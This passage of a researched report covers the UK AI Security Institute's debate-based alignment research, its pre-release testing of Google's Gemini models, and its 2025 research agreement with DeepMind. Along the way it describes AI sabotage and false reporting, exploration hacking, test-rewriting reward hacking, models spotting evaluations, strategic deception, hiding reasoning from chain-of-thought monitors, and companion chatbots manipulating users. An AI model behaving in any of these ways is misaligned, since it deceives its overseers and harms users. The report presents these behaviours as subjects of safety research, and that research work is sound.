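The institute had by then built on the protocol in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, which appeared in May 2025, a month before the protocol itself. The sketch applied debate to the danger that an AI agent used for an AI company's own research might secretly sabotage the work, for example by reporting false results. Each of the agent's tasks would take a person one to three weeks. One copy of the system discusses ideas with the researchers and cannot run code. Another runs experiments for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection, sends back something like a research paper, and is then reset.

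To show that this arrangement is safe, the company would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has reached a point where neither debater could do better by changing its strategy.
2. At that point, the system gives wrong or dishonest answers in only a small share of cases.
3. That share stays small in use, because training continues.
4. The company can tolerate that many errors without disaster.

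The second claim requires a protocol in which obfuscated arguments do not win. The first requires a way to rule out exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain winning arguments during training so that training never reinforces them. Buhl and colleagues had some early ideas for this but no working method. They also assumed that people would judge the final small questions reliably enough. They chose such a confined setting because of the fourth claim, since even one mistake by a system with access to the outside world might be too many.

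They wrote that nobody could yet make a strong case for alignment this way, and presented the sketch to show what was missing. By their account, it was the first detailed sketch of its kind about alignment and the first to rest mainly on a theory of training, with test results as supporting evidence. That made it vulnerable to errors in the theory. It also relied on the protocol whose proof later failed, so for more than a year the institute's most developed argument for alignment depended on a theorem without a valid proof. They had anticipated some of these problems and said that the structure should carry over to better protocols.

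### What the tests found

Proofs about ideal debaters are weak evidence of how real models argue or how real people judge, and experiments have given mixed results. Before 2025, researchers mostly found that debate helped when the debaters had information the judge lacked, such as the text of a story, and helped much less when they did not. Irving told The Cognitive Revolution that even the good results had a problem. In one well-known experiment, the judge had a tool that confirmed the debaters' quotations were real, but the honest debater still tended to win when the researchers turned it off. A capable liar should have been able to invent quotations, so the models were probably bad at lying or disinclined to do it, and stronger models might be both able and willing.

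*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reported five experiments in which 507 people judged claims about little-known scientific and technical subjects. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, argued both sides. Judges who read a debate chose the right one of two answers 57.6 per cent of the time, up from 41.3 per cent beforehand. When a single AI argued for one answer and the judge could ask it questions, accuracy did not improve. The gain from debate is real but modest, since guessing would give 50 per cent. The researchers also asked some judges about a related claim that the debate had not covered, and reported that the benefit carried over. The evidence for this is weak, because the improvement, from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, was not statistically significant.

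They also tried groups of judges, which Irving and the institute had suggested as a defence against debaters who learn to exploit one person's biases. This is one of the clearer signs of the institute's ideas shaping experiments elsewhere. Voting weighted by confidence raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent, the best result for human judges. Among AI judges, debate improved the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent but appeared to lower that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 85.3 to 78.9. Groups of AI judges did no better. Carro and others had found in 2025 that a judge may favour whichever debater speaks second, so in this experiment both debaters spoke at once.

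Whether an AI judge benefits from debate seems to depend on how capable it is. In a 2026 post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested code, logic and mathematics and found that debate worked better than a single adviser only when the judge was above a minimum level of ability. In *Debate with self play best of n optimization*, researchers had models produce several answers and kept those the judge preferred, a substitute for training that takes less compute. More rounds of debate made it harder to win by exploiting the judge, but improving both debaters together worked no better than improving one against a fixed opponent. This result is a little discouraging because the theory relies on two players keeping each other honest as both improve, though the researchers said it applied only to their settings.

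The most important test of the theory came from Irving's former employer. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family on competition mathematics, with a weaker Gemini model as judge. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, uses an AI judge's verdicts as rewards. Reward hacking is when the model learns to get high scores from the judge without doing the task. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy, except in a comparison model trained directly on them. Without debate, the judge's scores kept rising while the share of correct answers peaked and then fell. When a second copy of the model criticised each solution before the judge voted, accuracy held up for much longer. It peaked at 74.7 per cent, against 72.6 without debate and 77.3 for the comparison model.

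In practice the lasting accuracy matters more than the two extra points, because on a task with no answer key nobody would know when to stop training. But the result depended on limiting critiques to 150 words. In early runs without the limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues wrote that debaters would probably learn to exploit the judge unless restrained. In a similar experiment, Wells and others had found that the critic fooled the judge with false objections even as the solver improved. Kenton and colleagues attribute this to the easier problems in that experiment, which may be right, but they are explaining a result that conflicts with their own.

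None of these experiments tested prover-estimator debate. The DeepMind debates consisted of a solution and a critique, with a rebuttal in some runs, and did not use probabilities or recursion. Irving made the same point about the field in general, saying that people today run a few pragmatic rounds and should not expect the guarantees of the full schemes from them.

### Who worked where

The authors' affiliations show how closely the two organisations worked together on the theory and how separately on everything else.

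| Paper | Date | At DeepMind | At the institute | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI safety via debate* | May 2018 | None | None | Irving, Christiano and Amodei, at OpenAI |
| *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* | November 2023 | Brown-Cohen, Irving, Piliouras | None | None |
| *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* | May 2025 | None | Buhl, Pfau, Hilton, Irving | Buhl also at the Centre for the Governance of AI; Pfau also at New York University |
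| *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* | June 2025, corrected July 2026 | Brown-Cohen, Piliouras | Irving | Chen (Berkeley); Li and Xun (Austin) |
| *Debate is efficient with your time* | February 2026 | Brown-Cohen, Piliouras | Irving, Marshall | Newman (Haifa); Szegedy (Rutgers) |
| *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* | August 2026 | All eleven authors, one of whom has since left | None | None |

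The corrected version of the June 2025 paper gives Irving's affiliation as Resolution, with a note that he did the work at the institute. Jonah Brown-Cohen appears on every DeepMind paper in the table, including the training experiment, so he is the most obvious link between the theory and the lab's practical work. Both joint papers list two DeepMind researchers. The first appeared six months before the lab and the institute announced their research agreement in December 2025. The collaboration therefore began informally, between people who already knew each other.

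### The Alignment Project

Debate was only one of the approaches Irving wanted to pursue, and he thought no single one was very likely to work. In August 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund for researchers outside government. In its call for applications, *The Alignment Project*, the institute asked how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt (control) and how to design systems that do not attempt them (alignment).

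The AI Security Institute reported receiving more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and announced the first 60 grants in February 2026, so about one in 13 applications succeeded. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* listed winners in eight countries and promised a second round. The total funding available was £27 million, so the first 60 grants averaged at most £450,000.

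OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Microsoft also gave support, and Tom Quinn of the technology news site Digit listed Amazon's cloud business AWS and Anthropic among the other backers. The remaining support came from public research funders, charities, investors and overseas government bodies, including Australia's AI safety institute. Quinn did not list Google or Google DeepMind, even though DeepMind employed two of Irving's main collaborators and had signed a research agreement with the UK institute. The companies known to have backed the fund are Google's competitors, though Google may have helped in other ways.

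The fund's emphasis on theory seems to come from Irving. When his interviewer on The Cognitive Revolution suggested that the agenda reflected his taste for firm mathematical results, he agreed. He hoped to draw in experts from complexity theory (the study of how hard problems are to compute), game theory, learning theory and cognitive science, because alignment research had barely drawn on those fields. He was the sole named author of the project's post on cognitive science, a subject he had been trying to bring into alignment research since his paper with Askell. He did not expect anyone to prove that an AI system is safe. Theorists would have to make assumptions about how models learn and how people judge, prove what follows, and then check whether the assumptions hold in practice.

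He was frank about why it is hard to interest mathematicians in this work. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit Christiano founded, publishes conjectures for others to prove, each with a warning that a proof might only show that the center had asked the wrong question. Some early results were modest but practical. One theorist with a grant found that the best way to produce certain proofs was to have one model write them and a different one check them, because models are too lenient when checking their own work.

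### What would have happened without him

The institute would probably have taken up safety cases without Irving. Academics were already proposing them for AI in 2024, Marie Buhl was affiliated with a separate AI governance research centre, and the companies were also moving towards safety cases. Irving most likely made the work start sooner and focus more on loss of control.

Without Irving, the institute would probably not have worked on debate, or would have done so later and less. Debate was his idea, and he knew the people at DeepMind who could develop it. DeepMind continued the work without him. Its August 2026 experiment had no author from the institute, and the theory papers might well have appeared at DeepMind if he had stayed. His move had more effect on how the theory was used next, in a government safety case and, alongside other approaches, in a public fund. The move also gave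 him time to work on debate. His forum profile lists three posts from 2022 and 2023, when he was at DeepMind, one of them a job notice, and 14 posts between June 2024 and August 2025. Many had co-authors, and forum posts are a crude measure, but the increase fits his account of having failed to get the work going at DeepMind.

By May 2026 that experience had changed his mind about where safety research belongs. In *Reflections on AISI* he limited the work that fits best inside a company to things like full-scale reinforcement learning, or research that needs full access to the internals of the most advanced models. He blamed the narrowness of the labs' safety work on cultural preferences, comparative advantage and "a dose of groupthink", saying that people inside a lab easily come to see the part of the problem they are best placed to study as the important part. He also wrote that some of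 the institute's work is good because the institute is in government, and some simply because it is an independent research organisation with talented people.

The history of debate supports much but not all of this. Kenton and colleagues needed Google's models, its private training methods and a lot of computing power, and no outside group has matched their experiment. Irving also told The Cognitive Revolution that AI developers had done hardly any work on obfuscated arguments, although two of his co-authors on that problem were at DeepMind. However, academics with no stated connection to either organisation found the mistake in the proof, and researchers mostly at universities in Argentina and Europe ran the largest of these tests with human judges. Neither job required access to an advanced model's inner workings.

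## Testing Google's Gemini models, 2023 to 2026

Testing Gemini depended on Google choosing to share unreleased products, whereas the work on debate needed only a few people who already knew each other. Google has cooperated with the institute since 2023, but it shared one of its most important models only after the public could use it, and for months it would not tell journalists whether the institute had tested that model.

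### Promises of access

Sunak got the first promise at the Downing Street meeting in May 2023. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), he persuaded Hassabis, Altman and Amodei to let the government's new taskforce test their latest models before release. In June he told a technology conference in London that the labs had "committed to give early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". His officials had negotiated that wording with the labs, but nobody had settled whether access meant a copy of the model on secure government computers or just a link to a model running on the company's own.

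The government first asked for the models' weights, the numbers a model acquires in training. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model without its maker and study how it works inside. The labs refused. Weights are their most valuable property, and a company that gave them to one government could expect others to ask. Officials soon realized that their planned tests would work through an ordinary chat interface, so they dropped the request and privately admitted it had been a mistake. TIME reported that they also concluded that keeping the labs friendly mattered more than pressing them and risking the access officials already had.

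Because the institute tested the models over a link, company employees could watch the tests on their own servers. Some researchers feared that a company might then adjust its model to hide unsafe behaviour. As a compromise, the labs would keep no logs of the institute's tests and would not ask individual testers to identify themselves. The testers would not type classified information into the models. Irving explained that they could ask about a harmless virus instead, since a model that can plan advanced experiments on a harmless virus can do the same for a dangerous one.

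At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, nine leading AI companies made a broader promise to work with governments to test their next models before and after release, according to Hogarth. The UK government's announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, listed Google DeepMind among the institute's partners, and Hassabis welcomed the institute as a way to speed up work on safety tests. None of these promises included how long before a release the testers should receive a model.

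### The first tests

On 5 February 2024 Hogarth announced that pre-deployment testing had begun on models from leading companies. He did not name the models or the companies. The tests covered misuse of the models for chemical, biological or cyber attacks, their effects on individuals and society, their ability to act without supervision, and the strength of their safeguards.

The institute tested Gemini Ultra, then Google's most powerful model, before its release. TIME revealed this in January 2025, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, two of whom said the test had found no significant new risks. Google released Gemini Ultra to the public on 8 February 2024, three days after Hogarth's announcement, so it was probably one of the models he had in mind.

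Google had already handed over a major model for testing when Irving started at the institute in April 2024. CEPA, an American think tank, argued in 2026 that hiring from DeepMind and other leading labs helped the institute build trust with companies. That may be true of later tests, but the bargaining of 2023 better explains the first one. However, Summerfield was already involved with the institute by then, and Google knew that Irving would be joining.

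The AI Security Institute published its first test results in May 2024, shortly before the Seoul summit. It had run the tests the previous month on models already available to the public, so the results did not show which companies were giving it models before launch. By January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before launch: Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the tests in documents published at launch. The public learned about the Google test from anonymous sources, 11 months after Gemini Ultra's release.

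Irving told TIME that the science of evaluation was "not strong enough that we can confidently rule out all risks". With the access the institute then had, some of the experiments that would give more confidence could only happen inside the labs. He did not rule out asking for model weights again if the institute built a team that could use them.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google signed a set of voluntary commitments in Seoul in May 2024. Irving had checked their technical wording in his first weeks at the institute. Signatories promised to report publicly on what their models could do and how they had assessed the risks, and to explain whether outside bodies such as government institutes had taken part in testing.

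Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and claimed that it beat its rivals on standard industry tests by "meaningful margins". Google did not publish a model card, the document in which a developer describes how it built and tested a model. On 2 April a spokesperson told the business magazine Fortune (2025) that the model had gone through "pre-release testing", including internal evaluations, and that a safety report was on its way. The next day Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that there was no report yet because the release was "experimental", and that Google would publish one when the model was ready for full launch. But TIME pointed out that Google had opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users a few days earlier.

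Fortune also asked directly whether the institute had been involved in the testing, and Google did not answer, according to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems.

The model card appeared 22 days after the release. It was six pages long by Fortune's count and eight by TIME's, with only a brief section on safety. On 28 April Google added a 17-page document of results from specific evaluations. Google reported significant improvements in areas including hacking, but considered none of them dangerous yet. It said it had used outside testers but did not identify them. In its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated again in May, Google promised one detailed technical report for each family of models once the family was generally available. A longer report came out in late June.

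In July, an MP asked the technology secretary how he assessed Google's compliance with the Seoul commitments, according to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025). Feryal Clark, then a junior minister in his department, replied that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements and that the institute was in discussions with all major developers. She also welcomed a new safety framework from Google. She did not assess Google's compliance or say when the institute, which was part of her department, had received the model.

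On 29 August the campaigners published an open letter to Hassabis signed by parliamentarians from more than ten parties, including the former defence secretary Des Browne. Press reports gave the number of signatories as 60, while PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) lists 63. The signatories accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust". They complained that no safety report had accompanied the release, that the later model card gave no real detail about outside testing, and that Google had refused to confirm whether government agencies had taken part. They asked the company to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish a timetable for future safety reports, and to state which outside bodies tested each model and when.

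Google denied breaking its commitments. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) quotes a spokesperson as saying that Google's models "undergo rigorous safety checks, including by U.K. AISI", and that Gemini 2.5 was no exception. Google gave TIME the same statement and added that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute and three other outside testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, but that the institute had received it only after the release on 25 March.

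When TIME asked about timing, it learned that the institute had not tested the model before its public release. Readers of the general statement alone could easily have assumed otherwise, because Google described the checks as part of its "development process".

Late access did not clearly break the Seoul commitments. According to the passages that PauseAI UK quoted, companies had to test models "before deploying" them, but needed input from independent evaluators only "as appropriate". They also had to disclose "how, if at all," outside bodies such as governments were involved. The words "if at all" allow a company to test a model without any government, but give it much less room to keep quiet about whether one was involved. Google took five months to say what the institute's role had been, and did so only in reply to a journalist, so the parliamentarians were right on that point. The Bletchley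 promise was stricter about timing because it covered testing both before and after release, and Google did not keep the pre-release part for this model.

Google's argument that the release was an experiment is hard to accept because every free user could try the model. The delay also affected an area where the institute had particular expertise. Google wrote in its later *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) that Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first of its models to reach the company's early warning level for helping with cyber-attacks. After further checks, Google concluded that the model was still below the level it considers dangerous. The institute's hacking specialists could have checked that conclusion before release if they had received the model in time.

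Google was not alone in falling short on safety reports that year. By late August, Elon Musk's xAI still had not published one for Grok 4, released in July. OpenAI had taken 22 days to publish one for its Deep Research tool, as long as Google took to publish its first model card. Meta's model card for Llama 4 had about as little detail as Google's. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that his group had concentrated on Google because it was nearby. The letter is therefore good evidence of what Google did, but it doesn't show that Google behaved worse than its rivals.

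### Gemini 3 Pro

Google released its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, on 18 November 2025, and this time published safety results with it. Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai (2025) wrote in the launch post, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, that Google had "provided early access to bodies like the UK AISI", but did not say how early. They listed Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode separately, as industry experts who had made independent assessments.

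The safety report is much less specific. Google described the outside testers as "third party evaluator(s)", which conceals even how many there were. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz credited Google with publishing its safety results on time but could not understand why it would not name the testers. Named testers could confirm that Google had described their work accurately.

The outside groups chose their own methods, and Google's specialists compared the groups' findings with their own. For chemical and biological weapons, the testers found that the model might save trained people some time but gave others little help. They also found that it was better at sabotaging AI research than earlier Gemini models, though it could not reliably carry out complicated sabotage, and that it had a substantial tendency to deceive people strategically in certain limited situations. Google agreed with these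 findings and judged the risk of severe harm to be very low, because the model was not good enough at hiding what it did. Google's own tests again put the model at the early warning level for cyber-attacks, but below every level that Google considers dangerous.

None of these findings can be attributed to the institute. Hassabis and his colleagues said that the institute received early access and that the companies supplied assessments, so all the results in the report may have come from the companies. The outside testers also worked on an earlier version of the model. Google said that the final version was similar and had no materially greater abilities, but it relied on its own tests. Some gap is hard to avoid, because testers usually have to see a model before it is finished for their results to matter.

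In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute the same access before release as Google had for Gemini 3. Narayan, the AI minister, replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on which models it tests or has access to, because of commercial and security sensitivities, but that the institute aims to publish results where it can (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In most cases, therefore, the public learns about early access only if the company or an unnamed source discloses it.

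When Google DeepMind and the institute announced their research agreement in December 2025, Isaac and Larter (2025) wrote in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* that Google had worked with the institute since November 2023 to test its most capable models. The tests of Gemini Ultra and Gemini 3 Pro support this claim. The testing of Gemini 2.5 Pro is consistent with it only because the claim covers tests done after release.

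### Gemini 4 Argon

Google launched Gemini 4 Argon much more cautiously on 30 September 2026. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, reported that the first users were selected cyber security specialists in the Fairwind Program, who received the model without its usual restrictions on hacking so that they could find and repair software weaknesses. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* reported that Google was also providing the model through the American government's voluntary process for access before release. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google’s most ambitious AI model yet* reported that the wider release would follow once American agencies and a small group of trusted partners had finished testing.

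Narayan made the British tests public in a speech in October, an unusual case of a minister confirming which Google model the institute was testing. He had refused to discuss the subject nine months earlier. The tests of Argon are also hard to classify as before or after release. Some people outside Google were already using the model during the tests, but the public could not, so Google had not yet deployed it by the definition in the parliamentarians' letter.

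Google also published much more about this model. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is 217 pages long and lists sections on independent outside testing and on work with other third parties. In his review, *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi complained that he often could not tell what a score meant, and that Google sometimes compared Argon with whichever older model made it look better. He also noted that Google could no longer rule out that Argon had reached some of the levels it considers dangerous, though it had ruled them out for Gemini 3 Pro.

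He also reported that Argon is much more likely than earlier Gemini models to recognise a test. The evidence on whether this changes its behaviour is mixed. If a model behaves better whenever it detects signs of a test, outside testers will underestimate the risk, however early they get access. The 2023 compromise kept company employees from watching the institute's tests, but it does not prevent a model from detecting them. The institute studies this problem, according to the New York Times profile that The Indian Express carried.

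### Named results for other companies

The institute has been more open about some models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested a version of Claude and reported that it outperformed every other model they had tested on software tasks that could speed up AI research. They also found that its safeguards could be "routinely circumvented", as TIME noted.

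In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public, because it feared the model could find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks around the world. The institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to the model. It published its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely. In September 2026 the institute published results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, again naming the model.

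The table compares the public accounts of these tests.

| Model | Release | Institute's access | Public account of the testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | February 2024 | Before release | TIME, from unnamed sources, January 2025 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | Before release | Anthropic, in its launch documents |
| o1 | 2024 | Before release | OpenAI, in its launch documents |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | After release | Google: model card without testers' names in April; institute's role confirmed to TIME in August |
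| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | Before release, according to Google | Google: launch post naming the institute; safety report without testers' names |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Announced April 2026, no public release | While the model was restricted | The institute: named results within six days |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Before release | The institute: named results, September 2026 |
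| Gemini 4 Argon | Limited launch 30 September 2026 | Before wider release | Google: 217-page safety report; Narayan: speech confirming the tests |

Many of the institute's other findings do not identify individual models. The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* reported that it had tested more than 30 models since November 2023. The trends report, published in December 2025, gave combined figures to show the general direction, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025) reported that the testers had found ways around the safeguards of every model they tried, though this took 40 times as long as it once had.

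The clearest public criticism of Gemini came in May 2026, when The New York Times reported that the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The gaps concerned help with weapons and cyber-attacks. The newspaper did not say which versions of Gemini had failed, how they compared with Claude, or what Google changed afterwards.

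### Whether Google had an easier time

The institute included Google when it described the weaknesses of leading models in general. But a customer learns much more about a particular product from a named result than from a statement that every model has gaps. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, the public had to rely mostly on Google's own account of the testing. This could mean that the institute, whose chief scientist had come from DeepMind, treated Google more gently, but there are other possible explanations.

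The terms of access may differ between companies. CEPA wrote that the institute had reached agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and that all four had shared frontier models before deployment. It did not say whether a company can veto publication. The institute says it withholds many results for security and intellectual property reasons, and companies have an obvious interest in how both are judged. Anthropic and OpenAI named the institute in their launch documents in 2024, while Google would not confirm its role in testing Gemini 2.5 Pro until August 2025. If the institute needs a company's agreement to publish, this difference in openness could by itself account for the shortage of named results on Gemini. In its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google commits to involving outside parties only "where required or appropriate", which leaves most of the decision to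 Google. A difference in terms fits the record best, though outsiders can't confirm it while the terms are confidential.

Timing partly explains the case of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google gave the institute access only after the model's release, so the institute could not publish findings in time for the launch, when users and journalists would have been most interested.

The models' abilities probably mattered too. Anthropic had said that Mythos was too dangerous to release, so governments and security staff needed independent evidence quickly. Gemini 3 Pro raised less alarm. In Google's own tests it solved nearly twice as many difficult hacking exercises as its predecessors, but could not complete any of the new simulations of a full attack. Capability cannot be the whole reason, because the institute also published findings about Claude in 2024, when that model was not being withheld from the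 public. Capability would not excuse silence about Argon either, because Google promotes that model as highly capable at cyber security.

The institute's leaders also had ties to companies other than Google. Leung came from OpenAI, where Irving had also worked, and Hogarth was an early investor in Anthropic. Hogarth told the New York Times that he sold his stake after joining, to avoid a conflict of interest. If such ties led the institute to protect former employers or investments, it should have protected OpenAI and Anthropic too, yet those are the two companies whose models it has reported on by name. This is fairly strong evidence against simple favouritism towards old colleagues, but it is not conclusive, because a named result does not always hurt a company. Anthropic had already advertised how dangerous Mythos was, and a credible government test may have helped its reputation.

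The record does show caution towards all the labs. "We want to preserve our relationships with labs," Irving told TIME in January 2025, adding that this was hard to avoid "in a purely voluntary regime". Officials had reached the same view in the argument over weights, months before he arrived. The best example of someone going easy on Google in particular is Clark's reply in July 2025, when an MP asked for an assessment of the company's conduct and she praised its new framework. But she was a minister, and the government had its own reasons to avoid a quarrel with Google, one of the largest of the AI companies it wanted to invest in Britain. Narayan's refusal in January 2026 protected Google's competitors in the same way.

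If every company met the parliamentarians' third demand and said which outside bodies had tested each model and when, anyone could check whether Google's late delivery of Gemini 2.5 Pro was unusual or whether its rivals had done the same without disclosing it.

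## The December 2025 research agreement and the work behind it

Three weeks after the launch of Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind and the institute announced that they would do research together as well as test models. Their agreement of 11 December 2025 is a memorandum of understanding, which states what the two organisations intend to do. Each described it on its own website, and their descriptions differ slightly.

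### What the two sides announced

In the lab's announcement, Isaac and Larter listed four kinds of cooperation. The lab would share access to its proprietary models, data and ideas. The two organisations would publish joint reports, have their teams work together on more safety and security research, and hold technical discussions about difficult safety problems.

Isaac and Larter also named three research topics. The first is how to monitor the reasoning a model writes down before it answers. The second is "socioaffective misalignment", their term for a model that harms people's wellbeing even though it follows its instructions correctly. The third is the effect of AI on work. Researchers would simulate real tasks, have experts score and check them, and sort them by features such as complexity to try to predict long-term changes in the labour market.

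AISI's announcement, *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, is much shorter. It lists only two topics, reasoning and economic activity, and calls them "initial", so wellbeing may have been planned for later. It also promises shared access to "data and ideas" but doesn't mention models. Google may have considered model access part of the research, while AISI may have considered it part of testing.

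The text of the research agreement does not appear to be public. Neither organisation said in its announcement whether either would pay the other, who would decide what to publish, or whether Google could block findings it disliked. A veto would matter most for the work on wellbeing, where a bad result could embarrass Google because it sells a chatbot to the public.

### The government's wider deal

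On the same day, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which then ran the institute, published a broader agreement with Google DeepMind. *Google DeepMind agrees to sweeping partnership with U.K. government* (Kahn, 2025) described it mainly as a deal on materials science and clean energy, including nuclear fusion. One of the agreement's three sections covers security.

In DSIT's published *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), the lab agrees to give the institute "priority technical access" to its most advanced models and to exchange information about signs of accelerating AI progress, economic effects and new security risks. The agreement does not define "priority" or promise access before release. Even after the late delivery of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the public wording was no firmer than Sunak's 2023 phrase, "early or priority access".

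The agreement lasts 36 months from the last signature, until about December 2028. It is voluntary, has no legal force and creates no financial commitments. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, signed it with Hassabis. Burnham broke up her department seven months later. The reorganisation alone probably did not end the agreement, because it names the secretary of state as acting on behalf of the Crown.

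The same document covers products that Google might sell to the state. Google would explore a "Gemini for Government" offer for departments and try to develop a version of Gemini based on England's national curriculum. British scientists would get priority access to the lab's research tools. The two sides stated that taking part would neither help nor harm Google in competitions for public contracts, but this provision, like the rest of the agreement, is not binding.

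The government had already signed similar memoranda with Anthropic in February 2025, the day the institute was renamed, and with OpenAI that July. Like Google's, both covered the use of AI in public services and cooperation on security. OpenAI and Anthropic later helped to fund the Alignment Project, and the institute has published test results for their models by name. Google's known contribution is mostly access, joint research and its employees' time. On this evidence, the institute was close to all three companies.

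### Monitoring written reasoning

Many recent models write out their working before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and a person or another program can read it for signs that the model is about to misbehave. For example, an AI agent told to repair a program that fails its tests might instead rewrite the tests so that the broken program passes, and its final message may report only success. In similar cases, researchers have found phrases as blunt as "Let's hack" in the working, and a monitor that caught such a phrase could block the change.

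In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) gave two reasons to expect monitoring a model's written reasoning to work. On hard tasks, current language models have to write out their reasoning, because the text is the only place they can store intermediate results over many steps. On easier tasks they often write it out anyway, but this is only a tendency and could change. Korbak and colleagues thought the worst harms, such as a model secretly copying itself elsewhere, would probably require long planning, so the first, stronger reason would apply to them. They acknowledged that some dangerous actions may need little reasoning, and that a model could write harmless-looking notes while the important reasoning happened elsewhere.

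They also warned that developers could lose this advantage by accident. If training rewards only correct answers, a model may drift into a shorthand that nobody can read. If developers train the reasoning itself to look polite or safe, the model may learn to leave out the incriminating parts. Some new designs let models reason internally without words. Korbak and colleagues asked developers to measure how easy their models are to monitor, publish the results and consider them when deciding how to train. They did not ask companies to protect readable reasoning in every case, because training the reasoning directly might sometimes make a model safer.

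*Chain of Thought Monitorability* argues from existing evidence and reports no new experiment. The lab has since provided some support for its argument. Shah and Farquhar (2026) wrote in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that the lab's AGI Safety and Alignment Team had tested and confirmed the claim that models need to write down hard reasoning. They believe their work helped move the field from dismissing written reasoning as unreliable to "a tentative industry consensus" that it is worth keeping. They are judging their own influence, but the wide range of people who signed the 2025 paper makes their view plausible.

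The paper had 41 authors. Eleven worked at Google DeepMind, six at the institute, six at OpenAI and five at Anthropic, and the rest came from other companies, nonprofits and universities. Korbak, one of the two lead authors, was at the institute, and Rohin Shah of DeepMind was one of three senior authors. Irving was also an author, but so many organisations took part that his old job at DeepMind explains little about the collaboration. The authors stated that the views were their own and not necessarily their employers'. Five months later, DeepMind and the institute cited the paper as a foundation for their agreement.

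### When a model pleases its user too well

Fewer people are behind the wellbeing topic. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, February 2025) set out the idea that the lab later put in its announcement. Hannah Rose Kirk and Summerfield were affiliated with both Oxford and the institute, and Iason Gabriel was at Google DeepMind. The other two, Bertie Vidgen and Scott Hale, were at neither the institute nor Google DeepMind. All five thanked Irving, among others, for helpful discussions.

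Alignment researchers usually assume that people know what they want and that the AI has to learn it. Kirk and colleagues objected that what a person wants may change through long contact with the AI. If so, the AI partly creates the preferences people use to judge it. A user who relies on a chatbot may rate it highly for the same behaviour that made them dependent.

They called one form of this "social reward hacking". In ordinary reward hacking, a cleaning robot might knock over vases so that it can clean up more mess. In the social version, the system uses emotional cues to score well at the expense of the user's long-term wellbeing. For example, a companion chatbot trained to keep conversations going may learn that people stay longer if it sounds hurt when they say goodnight, even if nobody at the company intended this.

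Kirk and colleagues cited reports of chatbots from the companion app Replika discouraging users from deleting the app, and of users grieving when companies changed or closed such services. They connected this to the familiar worry in AI safety that a system might resist being switched off. A chatbot with devoted users doesn't need to resist, because those users may object to the shutdown themselves.

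Kirk and colleagues described three conflicts that a designer would have to settle:

- An assistant can give people what they want now or push them towards what they would value later. One that always writes a student's essays satisfies the student but may leave them unable to write.
- An assistant can help people choose, but it also shapes what they choose, and it is difficult to say when advice becomes undue influence.
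- Companionship from an AI can relieve loneliness, but it may also make the compromises of human friendship harder to bear.

They based the three on psychological research into people's needs for competence, autonomy and connection with others.

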